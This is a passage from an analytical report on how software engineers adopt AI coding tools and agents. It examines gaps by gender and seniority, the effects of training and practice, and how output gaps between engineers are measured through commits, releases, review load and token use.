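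This fits the result that reviewers who used AI imposed no penalty. But Butler and colleagues kept the authors' sex ambiguous, so they couldn't test whether women at Microsoft are still penalized more than men for using AI. They also didn't check whether each reviewer had noticed the sentence about AI, and reviewers who missed it couldn't have lowered their ratings because of it.

### Doubts, craft, job fears and lack of time

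In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), 38 engineers who don't use AI gave a range of reasons, and no single one dominated. About 23% lacked the skills or the time, 21% said they didn't need the tools, 19% thought the tools weren't good enough or didn't trust what they produced, and 13% had security concerns. Since 23% is only about nine engineers, the order of these reasons could easily change in a larger survey.

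Engineers' doubts about quality often depend on their work, so two engineers with the same licence can sensibly make opposite decisions about using the tool. In a survey of 57 users at large organisations, *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) found 13 who had gained little or nothing. Some needed complex or unusual logic that the assistant couldn't write. Others used a programming language or an editor that it didn't support. A senior engineer interviewed for *From Junior to Senior* (2026) said an AI tool had proposed a model-training method that ran correctly but was useless at the company because it clashed with the company's own versions of build software.

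The type of work could also explain part of the difference between men and women if they tend to have different assignments. Gai and her co-authors say that job function can't account for the gaps at their company. That rules out differences between, say, programmers and testers as the explanation. It is less convincing for differences between programmers with the same title, since one might maintain an old payment system while another builds prototypes.

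Some people avoid AI because they care about writing code themselves. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists who program* (2025), one respondent wrote "I need to know what my code does" and said the best way to know was to write it. Only five of the ethical objections in that survey were about professional standards of this kind, compared with 25 about the environment and 24 about how AI companies build and train their models. Caring about the craft doesn't always reduce use. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) describes an earlier survey in which developers were less open to AI in work close to their professional identity, but used it more where it complemented what they found meaningful.

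There is little direct evidence that fear of replacement keeps engineers from using AI. According to a Fortune (2026) article on the AI gender gap, women in general are more likely than men to worry about what AI will do to their jobs. Political scientists Beatrice Magistro and Sophie Borwein, whose research the article cites, found that women saw AI as riskier than men did, both in jobs that AI threatened and in jobs that it complemented. If fear of job loss fully explained this difference, it should have been much smaller in the jobs that AI complemented. General caution about uncertain benefits fits the finding better. Fear could also lead engineers to use AI, since those worried about falling behind have a reason to learn it.

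Lack of time is probably the easiest of these reasons to believe and the hardest to separate from the others. An engineer who says there was no time to learn a tool has usually judged other things more urgent, perhaps because the tool seemed unreliable. Gai, Hou and Tu asked about the perceived cost of learning and about how much people enjoyed their work. Accounting for their answers about AI only reduced the link between expected penalty and adoption from 0.27 to 0.26. The expected penalty is therefore distinct from these reasons, but not necessarily more influential.

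### The gap outside one company

Women also use AI less than men outside that company and in other occupations. For *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) surveyed 18,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations where AI was likely to be useful, and linked their answers to official records. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work. The gap appeared in every occupation and persisted among coworkers.

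Among Danish workers, the likelihood of using ChatGPT fell by 0.7 percentage points with each extra year of age. Users had also earned slightly more than non-users before ChatGPT existed, despite having less experience on average. The researchers conclude that the higher achievers in each age group were more likely to take it up. This supports the third premise of the argument about split teams, which depends partly on stronger workers using the tools more.

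Coding agents seem to have produced a larger gender gap than chatbots did, at least among academics. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March. Four in five had tried AI in their research, but only 20% used an agent such as Claude Code more than once a week. Researchers with typically male names used agents this often at more than twice the rate of those with typically female names. The gap was slightly wider among people who had already tried AI, so women's reluctance to try AI can't fully explain it. The gap also held among researchers in the same discipline and at the same career stage.

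Anthropic recruited these people for a study that offered them accounts on its expensive Claude Max plan. They were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, and some may have joined because they couldn't otherwise afford a coding agent. Universities provide coding agents less evenly than the Chinese company provided its assistant. Researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use one, which might reflect money as much as interest. Unequal access could therefore explain some of the unequal use in this survey.

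*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), a large study of code published on GitHub, estimated how much of that code was written by AI and found no significant difference between men and women. Its method doesn't depend on what people admit to. But women who publish code on GitHub have chosen to work in public, so they may not be typical of women in software companies. The study also doesn't cover private company code, so it can't distinguish a woman who uses an assistant on that code every day from one who never uses an assistant at work.

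### After agents became routine

By early 2026, hardly any engineers in the surveys avoided AI altogether. For *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026*, Gergely Orosz surveyed readers of his newsletter, *The Pragmatic Engineer*. Of the 906 people who replied, 95% used AI at least once a week. They were experienced (the median had worked for 11 to 15 years) and subscribed to a newsletter about software engineering, so they were almost certainly ahead of the average. Even so, only 55% used agents regularly, and those with a negative opinion of AI barely used agents at all.

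Around one in eight of Orosz's respondents used whichever model their company set as the default, so a weak default would hold them back.

Engineers now differ more in how much they use AI than in whether they use it. Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, found that the share of its respondents using agents at work every day rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026. In September, LeadDev's *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?* (2026) put adoption of Claude Code at 78% but daily use at 50%. American workers as a whole show a similar pattern. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) used Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 employees and found that the share who used AI frequently grew from under 10% in 2023 to over 27% in early 2026. Since 2024, that growth had come from occasional users becoming frequent ones, and few new people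 had started using AI.

These surveys don't show whether women in software have caught up. Orosz's published results don't divide agent use by sex, and no employer seems to have released figures on agent use comparable to the Chinese company's. The 12-point gap in that company's data may have closed once AI became part of everyday work, or it may have reappeared in the use of agents, as Anthropic's survey suggests it could.

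There is more evidence about seniority. In Orosz's survey, 63% of engineers at staff level and above (the most senior technical grades) used agents regularly, against 46% of team leads and engineering managers. Stack Overflow found that 52% of software architects used agents daily, compared with 40% of developers. Younger engineers had been the keener users of the Chinese company's assistant. Age is not the same as rank, but agents may well suit experienced people better than autocomplete did, because someone has to divide the job into pieces and judge the results. The pattern is reversed among social scientists, where just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs use agents every week, and less than half that share of tenured professors do. Anthropic points out that the junior researchers are more likely to work directly with code and data.

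The best evidence on how engineers use an agent they can all access comes from Microsoft's records. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed engineers who could all use the command-line version of GitHub Copilot between January and April. They excluded anyone with a Claude Code licence because those engineers already had an alternative. Junior engineers had 13% to 14% lower odds of trying the agent than mid-level engineers, and those one grade above mid-level had about 22% higher odds. Years at the company made almost no difference.

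All the engineers had the same access to the agent. Those who had often used Copilot in their editor were more likely to try the agent but less likely to keep using it, perhaps because they had a familiar tool to go back to. Those who had previously merged the most code were more likely both to try it and to keep using it. The study didn't examine differences by sex.

Colleagues mattered far more than rank. If more than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager had used the agent in the past two weeks, an engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher than if nobody had. An engineer with a 5% chance of starting in a given week in a group with no users would have had about a 14% chance in a group with that many. If an engineer's own manager used the agent, the odds were 82% higher. Murphy-Hill and colleagues can't tell how much of this is influence, since similar people, or people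 with similar work, tend to end up in the same group. Either way, users would tend to cluster, and the sharpest differences may be between neighbouring teams rather than within them.

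## What training and practice add

Two engineers can use the same agent equally often and get very different results because one is better at working with it. People tend to call this AI skill, and it includes three separate abilities. Operating the tool means giving the agent a clear task and the right files, choosing a suitable model, and knowing when to stop it and start again. Judging its output means noticing when code is wrong, insecure or badly designed even though it runs. Knowing the codebase means understanding things about one company's software that an outsider couldn't guess, such as which old service nobody may change or why invoices round down.

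A short course can teach engineers to operate a tool, because the advice is much the same for everyone and they can try it out on the spot. In *Prompt Coach* (2026), professional developers wrote prompts for three tasks, spent an hour with an AI tutor and then wrote more prompts. Their average score for prompt quality rose from 63 to 72, though a better prompt doesn't guarantee better code. The gain is also probably overstated, because the model that scored the prompts had the same setup as the one that evaluated prompts for the tutor, so participants may partly have learned what that model scores highly. Years of programming experience had almost no relation to the first score (a correlation of 0.11), so being a good engineer doesn't automatically make someone good at prompting.

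Learning to judge output takes longer than learning to prompt, because an engineer first has to know what correct code looks like. Baolin and Harvey, in *Balancing AI tensions*, describe comments from 1,110 Google software engineers in the third quarter of 2025. One engineer had used AI to work faster in unfamiliar areas and sometimes felt it was "the blind leading the blind". Tips on prompting wouldn't have helped this engineer much. Many others wrote that the time they saved on writing code went into checking it, so an engineer who checks slowly or badly loses much of the benefit.

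An outside trainer can't teach knowledge of the codebase. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) interviewed junior developers, and in 12 of 13 accounts juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues about syntax or which library to use, because AI answers those questions, but still asked about project conventions, business rules and architecture. Teams can write some of this knowledge down. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 Microsoft developers and found them turning their unwritten knowledge into instructions and standards for the AI to follow. A newcomer whose agent reads those instructions gets some of the benefit of that knowledge before learning the system.

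Understanding the problem seems to matter more than having a programming job. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated how expert each user seemed at the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about Rust would count as a novice. It also judged whether the user had succeeded, and a success counted as verified only if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level and above. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%.

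When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of users with more expertise. But Claude inferred expertise partly from how precisely users gave directions and from who corrected whom. The true effect of expertise may be smaller, because precise directions are also a sign of skill with the tool, and a session that goes badly can make anyone look like a novice. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so engineers trying to catch up may only need a working grasp of the problem.

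### Training and encouragement at work

Randomised trials of AI training for working engineers or office staff are rare. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank in which about 100 participants had two weeks of training in GitHub Copilot, then solved programming tasks 42.3% faster with it than without it. The experiment didn't compare trained and untrained users, so it can't show what the training added.

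Better evidence that a short lesson can create a lasting habit comes from students. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) compared four kinds of lesson that taught students in an introductory programming course to write prompts that would help them learn. A brief reminder raised scores by 8 percentage points, while an exercise in which students selected prompts and then wrote their own raised them by 51. The extra time some lessons took didn't explain the differences between them. All four groups still had gains six weeks later, but employees with deadlines may not keep up the habit as well.

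The best data on ordinary workplaces come from *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), which surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including software development, in late 2024. Where employers encouraged the use of AI chatbots, 83% of workers had used one for work and 21% used one every day, compared with 47% and 8% where employers didn't. Women were less likely than men in the same occupation to have used a chatbot, by 12 percentage points without encouragement, 5 points with it, and 3.6 points where employers provided training.

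Some of that narrowing is inevitable, because the gap can't stay large once nearly everyone has tried the tool. Frequent use is a better test. The gap was smaller with training at every level of use, including daily use, but encouragement alone may have widened the gap in frequent use. In the previous year's survey, women were more likely than men to cite a lack of training as a reason for not using ChatGPT.

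*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a revision of the same paper, compares chatbot use under different employer measures. Where employers took no measures, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work. The share was 57% where the employer only provided a company chatbot, 69% where it only provided training, and 76% where it only encouraged use. Where employers did all three, 93% had used a chatbot and 28% used one daily. Encouragement costs almost nothing, yet it was associated with more use than training was.

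Users who had training but no encouragement also reported smaller benefits. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that such courses aim to prevent misuse, and they found that workers with training were especially likely to have taken on new tasks in AI ethics and compliance. A company can therefore report that it has trained its engineers even if the course only taught them what information to keep out of a chatbot.

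The researchers call these estimates descriptive. Some employers may have encouraged chatbots because their staff were already keen, so the estimates could partly reflect that existing enthusiasm. The results held up when the researchers accounted for the firm's age, size and productivity, and for the tasks each worker did. Workers also reported their own benefits, and probably overstated them. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on coding assistants and found that studies based on opinion were mostly positive, while studies that measured results had many more neutral and negative findings. Even so, Danish software developers whose employers encouraged chatbots reported saving only about 7% of their working time.

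The survey is also the best recent source on who gets training. By late 2024, 30% of workers in these occupations had taken a course on AI chatbots, usually one organised by their employer. Employers' chatbot measures were most common in journalism and marketing and least common in teaching. The measures seem to apply to whole workplaces, because people at the same workplace gave very similar answers about them. But similar firms often had quite different policies for the same occupation.

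If software follows this pattern, unequal training creates larger gaps between employers than between teammates. But a course open to everyone can still attract mostly people with time to spare. There is little good evidence on whether firms train senior engineers before junior ones, and such evidence would bear directly on the argument about split teams.

### Learning a new library with AI

Engineers also pick up skills by doing their work, and AI changes that work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that tested the effect on 52 engineers, most of them junior, who had used Python at least weekly for over a year. None knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, such as waiting for one website to respond while handling another request.

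Everyone did a ten-minute warm-up without AI and then had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Both groups received written instructions, and one half could also use an AI assistant in a sidebar, which had access to their code and could produce a correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding Trio's concepts. The engineers knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers had told them to work as fast as they could.

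The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill an engineer needs most when checking an agent's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily have been chance. Some engineers in that group spent up to 11 minutes writing queries. The engineers without AI ran into more errors, including errors with the Trio concepts that the quiz covered. Anthropic, which ran the study, thinks that solving these errors taught them how to debug.

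Scores within the AI group varied widely. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the engineers by how they used the assistant.

| How the engineer used AI | Engineers | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
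| Had AI do everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 engineers in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. The engineers who only asked about concepts were also quick, taking two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and they scored 26 points higher.

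These differences between habits are much weaker evidence than the difference between the two main groups. The 86% comes from two people, and although the researchers decided at random which engineers got AI, the engineers chose how to use it. The ones who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more capable, and so may have done well anyway.

The main result also has limits. The quiz came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later, and the assistant was a chat window, which leaves the engineer more to do than a modern agent does. The best reason to test engineers without AI, even if they will always have it, is that someone still has to notice when it is wrong. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the same pattern in other controlled experiments on learning. AI often improved people's work while they had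 it but left their ability without it unchanged or lower, depending a lot on how they used it. The paper adds that there is no proof yet that AI erodes learning on a large scale.

### Juniors with tools and no teaching

A junior engineer who gets an agent and no guidance will naturally use it to finish tickets. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, some of the engineers who did this were the fastest and made few or no errors, which would have pleased their manager. The problem would appear later, when an agent makes a subtle mistake and the junior can't find it. Senior engineers who learned to debug before AI already know how to find such mistakes. A team could therefore end up with one group that can check AI's work and another that has to ask for help, even though everyone has the same licence and closes a similar number of tickets.

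Juniors may not notice when they learn less with AI. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users from many occupations, Anthropic (2026) found that 68% felt they learned more with AI, and people who delegated most of their work were as likely to think so as anyone else, although the engineers who delegated everything in the experiment averaged only 39% on the quiz. By contrast, most of the junior developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* thought learning with AI was shallower, and one expected never to be as good a programmer as someone who grew up without it. Both impressions could be right, since people may learn about more subjects with AI but understand each less well.

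Baolin and Harvey recommend that juniors review the AI's architectural decisions with a senior engineer, and that teams consider writing complex components by hand. This advice is sensible but takes up the time of senior engineers, who may already be busy reviewing more code than before. Teaching juniors to ask for explanations takes less of their time, since the lessons in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* suggest that such a habit can last at least six weeks. A trial would still have to test whether engineers who learn the habit then understand more code.

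### Do people get better with practice?

In the March report of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) used conversations from one week in February to compare people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. They brought more work to Claude, and were more likely to refine an answer over several messages than to hand over the whole task.

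Experienced users might succeed more often because they choose easier or more suitable tasks. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow kind of task, the difference in success rates fell to about 3 points. It rose to about 4 when Anthropic also accounted for the model, the type of use and the country. Task choice therefore explains some of the difference but not most of it.

Self-selection could explain the rest. People who find Claude useless tend to stop using it, so they drop out of the longer-standing group. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other half in 50%, for an average of 65%. If a quarter of the first half and half of the second leave within six months, the remaining users average 68%, a rise of 3 points without anyone learning anything. The earliest users may also have been more technical already. Anthropic acknowledges both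 problems, and its data come from one week, so they can't show whether any individual improved.

Claude judged which conversations had succeeded, and a practised user may write in a way that makes success look clearer. Even if practice explains the whole difference, 4 points is a small gain for six months or more, and seems unlikely to split a team on its own.

When Borg and colleagues had developers add a feature to a web application in late 2024, using AI cut the median completion time by 30.7%. For developers who already used AI habitually, the estimated speedup was 55.9%. Habitual users may have become faster through practice, or they may have made AI a habit because it suited them from the start. Participants weren't randomly assigned to be habitual users, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

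The main challenge to the value of practice is the timing of the gains. Demirer and colleagues found that early adopters of Claude Code gained more when better models arrived, not steadily as they spent more time with the tool. If practice were the main cause, their gains should have grown gradually even between launches. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code sessions, success rates rose over seven months both for people in software jobs and for everyone else, while the gap between them stayed at about 5 points, as one would expect if better models were helping everybody.

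Practice could still have an effect that this timing hides. An engineer who already knows how to divide up work and check the results may get more from a new model on its first day than someone who has never used an agent. But if better models provide most of the gain, an engineer who starts late with the newest model can catch up fairly quickly, while one with a year's practice may fall behind if their employer allows only an older model.

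## How to measure the gap between engineers

If one engineer merges ten changes a month and a colleague merges five, the gap can be measured as a ratio of two or a difference of five changes. An AI tool can shrink the ratio while widening the difference, so two people can disagree about whether the same team is splitting into tiers. The answer also depends on what they count, because the same tool affects lines of code, pull requests and releases very differently.

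### Ratios and differences

Let S be the output of the stronger engineer and W the output of the weaker one.

relative gap = S ÷ W

absolute gap = S − W

Suppose a tool raises the stronger engineer's output by a fraction s and the weaker engineer's by a fraction w. Then:

new relative gap = (S ÷ W) × (1 + s) ÷ (1 + w)

new absolute gap = (S − W) + (s × S) − (w × W)

If the weaker engineer's output grows by w percent from a starting level of W, and the stronger engineer's by s percent from S, the relative gap shrinks whenever w is larger than s. The absolute gap shrinks only if the weaker engineer adds more units of output, which requires w ÷ s to be larger than S ÷ W. For example, if the stronger engineer starts with twice the output, the weaker one's percentage gain must be more than twice as large for the absolute gap to shrink.

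For example, the stronger engineer might merge ten changes and the weaker engineer five. If the tool raises the stronger engineer's output by 20% and the weaker engineer's by 30%, they merge 12 and 6.5. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.85, but the difference grows from 5 to 5.5.

Whether to measure the gap as a ratio or a difference depends on the decision. When a company divides a bonus pool in proportion to output, the ratio of the engineers' outputs determines each person's share. For a manager choosing who should take on a project, the difference is a better guide to how much work the team loses by choosing the weaker engineer.

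### Following 100,000 developers

Demirer and colleagues provide some real numbers for these formulas. They combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of Copilot use, and studied more than 100,000 developers who adopted an AI coding tool in 2022 or 2025. For Claude Code, they dated adoption from a developer's first commit of an instruction file for the tool. For asynchronous agents, they used the first pull request an agent opened for the developer.

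The researchers used a matched event study, which lines developers up by the week they adopted a tool and compares each with a similar developer who didn't. Each match had opened a pull request on the same date, or in the same week, one year earlier, and had made a similar number of commits in the preceding 11 weeks. The researchers went back a year because many apparent non-users in 2025 could have been using AI privately. Requiring a pull request mattered because people tend to try new tools when they are already busy.

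The researchers then divided everyone's output by their own earlier average:

effect = (adopter's commits ÷ adopter's earlier average) − (match's commits ÷ match's earlier average)

Commits jumped in the first weeks as people experimented, so the main estimates come from weeks 21 to 30 after adoption. The table shows the effect on weekly commits for four equal groups of developers, divided by how active they were before adoption.

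| Tool | Least active quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Most active quarter | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +85% | +26% | +21% | +21% | +36% |
| Synchronous agents | +217% | +113% | +79% | +62% | +109% |
| Asynchronous agents | +105% | +35% | +17% | +7% | +34% |

The row for asynchronous agents counts only commits in pull requests that an agent opened. The 180% total for all three generations is the sum of the three average effects.

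Among synchronous agents, Claude Code raised commits by 199%, Codex by 94% and Copilot's agent by 43%. The study can't separate the effect of each tool from differences between its users, and the people who chose Claude Code may have been better placed to benefit from any agent. The figures therefore don't measure how many commits an engineer loses by getting the wrong licence.

Developers may adopt AI tools when they are about to do a lot of work anyway. To test this, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra features for collaboration, and Docker packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine. Activity jumped when people adopted either one, but the jump faded within about five weeks. By weeks 21 to 30, the estimate for GitHub Pro was 14% and indistinguishable from zero, and Docker's was 23%. Docker probably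 helps developers, but even if the whole estimate came from busy people adopting it, subtracting 23 points from the 109% for synchronous agents would leave 86%.

These tests make the effect hard to dismiss, but its exact size is less certain. A developer who adopts an agent because of a new job or a year-long project could stay busier for all 30 weeks. The averages also leave out anyone who has stopped committing in public altogether.

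### Who has the agent changes the gap

Before adopting agents, developers in the least active quarter averaged 0.4 commits a week, and those in the most active quarter averaged 20.7. Applying the effects of synchronous agents to those averages gives four cases.

| Who has agents | Least active, commits a week | Most active, commits a week | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.40 | 20.70 | 20.3 | 52 |
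| Everyone | 1.27 | 33.53 | 32.3 | 26 |
| Only the most active | 0.40 | 33.53 | 33.1 | 84 |
| Only the least active | 1.27 | 20.70 | 19.4 | 16 |

When everyone has an agent, the ratio between the most and least active developers halves, but the difference grows by 12 commits a week. Agents help the least active proportionally more, but tripling their 0.4 commits a week adds less than one. For the same reason, taking agents away from the least active raises the ratio from 26 to 84 but adds less than one commit a week to the difference. When developers are this far apart, nearly all the growth in the difference comes from giving agents to the most active, whether or not others have them.

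Engineers on the same team are usually closer in activity. Developers in the second and third quarters by activity started at 1.5 and 4.2 commits a week, a difference of 2.7 and a ratio of 2.8. When both have agents, they reach about 3.2 and 7.5, a difference of 4.3 and a ratio of 2.4. If only the more active developer has an agent, the difference is 6.0 and the ratio 5.0. If only the less active developer has an agent, the difference falls to 1.0, with the two at 3.2 and 4.2. Measured in commits, unequal access therefore matters more between engineers who started out fairly similar.

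These calculations are approximate because they apply an average percentage to an average starting point. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise only 11%, from 101 to 112. The same problem affects the most active quarter of developers, because a few extremely busy people make a large share of that group's commits.

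The researchers also estimated the effect in actual commits for each tenth of developers. The most active tenth gained only 11.6%, and the next tenth gained 25%. If the whole top quarter gained 11.6%, giving everyone agents would raise the absolute gap from 20.3 to 21.8, far less than the 32.3 in the table. The least active tenth gained much more (1,285%), so the gap between the most and least active tenths may not have grown at all. These estimates also imply a smaller gap between the two middle quarters than the table does. Gains in the tenths that make up most of the third quarter ranged from 36% to 66%. If the third quarter gained 50%, the gap between the middle quarters with agents for both would be about 3.1, only slightly above where it started.

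A rough check supports the same conclusion. The percentages for the four quarters imply that synchronous agents added an average of 4.7 commits a week. Measured directly, the increase was 4.1 for Claude Code, 1.6 for Codex and 1.2 for Copilot's agent. The evidence that the relative gap fell is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the absolute gap rose.

These groups also may not correspond to weak and strong engineers, because activity doesn't measure skill. Somebody with 0.4 public commits a week may be an excellent engineer whose employer keeps its code private, or who spends the week on design. And these developers don't share an employer, a codebase or a manager, so the gaps between them can't show how far apart colleagues are.

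### From lines of code to releases

Commits are only one possible measure. The next table shows much larger or smaller effects for the same developers at other stages of the work.

| Output | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Claude Code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +981% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +288% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +199% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +146% |
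| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +49% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +29% |

If two engineers produced the same amount until one of them got Claude Code, these averages suggest that engineer would now change nearly eleven times as many lines as the other and make three times as many commits, but contribute to only 1.3 times as many releases. A manager who charted lines of code would see two classes of engineer, even though a customer waiting for new versions might not notice much difference.

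The last row may be zero for some tools. Codex raised human-written commits by 94% but releases by only 0.2%, and Copilot's synchronous agent raised releases by 1.3%. Neither increase in releases is distinguishable from no effect.

Part of the increase in lines could be longer code, since agents are known for writing more than a task needs. But longer code doesn't increase the number of commits or releases, so it can't explain why the effect keeps falling from commits to releases. Developers might also have split their work into more, smaller commits, but lines per commit did not fall.

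Releases are closer than commits to what users receive, but they show less about who did the work. The study counted how many of the projects a developer had worked on in the past twelve weeks issued a release that week. A release therefore counted for everyone who had recently contributed to the project, whether they wrote most of the release or fixed a typo.

Even released software may go unused. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time for apps than before. App stores leave out the internal software that many company engineers build, so this evidence is only a reason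 not to assume that more software means more value.

### Why extra code gets stuck

Demirer and colleagues explain the falling effects with a production function, a formula for how inputs combine into output. Each stage above writing lines combines material from the stage below with new effort, such as review:

output = [a × material^r + (1 − a) × effort^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0, code and review combine in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and a workshop with a hundred frames and two wheels can build only one bicycle. With a high σ, a team could make up for missing review by writing more code. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions. If the cost of review rose by 1% relative to the cost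 of code, a team would lower its ratio of review to code by only about 0.25%.

The next formula shows how much of a gain gets through one stage. If the material grows by a factor A and people put in the same effort as before, the stage's output grows by a factor G:

G = [θ × A^r + (1 − θ)]^(1/r)

Here θ is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when its material rises by 1%, starting from the pre-AI situation. The best fit for autocomplete was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which gives r = −3.

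Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. When A is 3.28, G is 1.54, so the model predicts 54% more files changed (the measured increase was 51%). Each stage's G is then used as A for the next stage. This predicts increases of 30% in commits (36% measured), 19% in pull requests (11% measured), 13% in projects (14% measured) and 9% in releases (10% measured).

The formula also limits how much writing more code can increase releases by itself. If a tool could write unlimited code, A^−3 would fall to zero, files would rise by at most 59%, and releases would rise by at most 9.5%. Autocomplete already provides nearly all of that increase in releases, so an engineer with the unlimited tool would ship hardly more than a colleague using the 2022 version of Copilot.

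Agents exceed this ceiling because they also help at later stages. Synchronous agents raised releases by 20%, about twice the model's maximum for a tool that only writes lines. Asynchronous agents raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, as expected for tools that open pull requests themselves. In the model, AI output counts only up to the amount that people can review. If future agents do more of the review, unequal access to them could affect releases much more than it does now.

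The value of 0.25 is tentative because the researchers fitted two numbers to five effects from one tool, assumed that every stage behaves alike, and held people's effort fixed. In practice, an engineer who writes code faster can use the saved hours for reviewing. The researchers themselves call the model highly stylised. It is most useful for showing why a huge increase in code can coexist with a small increase in releases.

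### One engineer's code is another's review

On a team, releases are often limited by the work of someone other than the code's author. The average effects for synchronous agents imply that a pull request now contains around five times as many changed lines as before (8.4 times the lines, spread over 1.65 times the pull requests). A colleague has to read these larger pull requests, while the author gets the credit for them.

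For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company where AI is widely available. They asked some survey respondents to compare reviewing code now with reviewing it before colleagues used AI to write it.

| Compared with before AI | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that are too large | 60% | 13% |
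| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Authors who can't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Pull requests described without the needed context | 20% | 47% |

Not everything got worse, as the last row shows, and most respondents thought AI had made their own reviewing faster and better. But developers who used AI for review were slightly more likely to struggle to keep up than those who didn't, perhaps because people with too many reviews turn to AI for help. One interviewee kept hearing developers ask, "When do I do my own work?" These answers rely on memory, and developers who resent reviewing may have been more eager to respond.

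The burden of reviewing other people's code can distort the measured gap between engineers. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu and Poonacha K., 2025) studied open-source projects after Copilot arrived. Output rose, mainly because less experienced contributors produced more, but their code needed more rework. The experienced core developers reviewed 6.5% more code, and their own code output fell by 19%.

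On a hypothetical team, a senior engineer writes ten changes a month and a junior writes five. The junior gets an AI tool and now writes eight. The senior spends more time correcting the junior's work, so the senior's output drops by 19%, to 8.1. A chart of changes written would show almost no gap between them. But the total has risen by only about one change, and the junior's three extra changes depend partly on the senior's reviewing, which the chart doesn't count. The gap could narrow this way even if the tool hadn't made the junior any more capable.

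A senior engineer using several agents can send colleagues more code than they have time to read, so their own output falls while the senior engineer's rises. Part of the measured gap then comes from work that has shifted from the senior engineer to colleagues.

### Tokens count the wrong thing

Employers already know exactly how many tokens each engineer uses, and some treat that number as a measure of productivity. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) tested that idea by tracking the tokens and commits of 404 engineers for five weeks at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools.

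Engineers' token use was only loosely related to how many commits they made. The researchers sorted engineers' weeks into five groups by number of commits. Within each group, token use in a week at the 90th percentile was between 39 and 240 times that in a week at the 10th percentile. When an engineer's token use doubled from one week to another, commits rose by about 10%.

Comparing engineers by token use doesn't help much, because it greatly exaggerates the difference in how many commits they make. Engineers who used twice as many tokens made about 8% more commits. Over the five weeks, an engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens as one at the 10th. If the same relationship holds across that range, the heavier user would make about 60% more commits.

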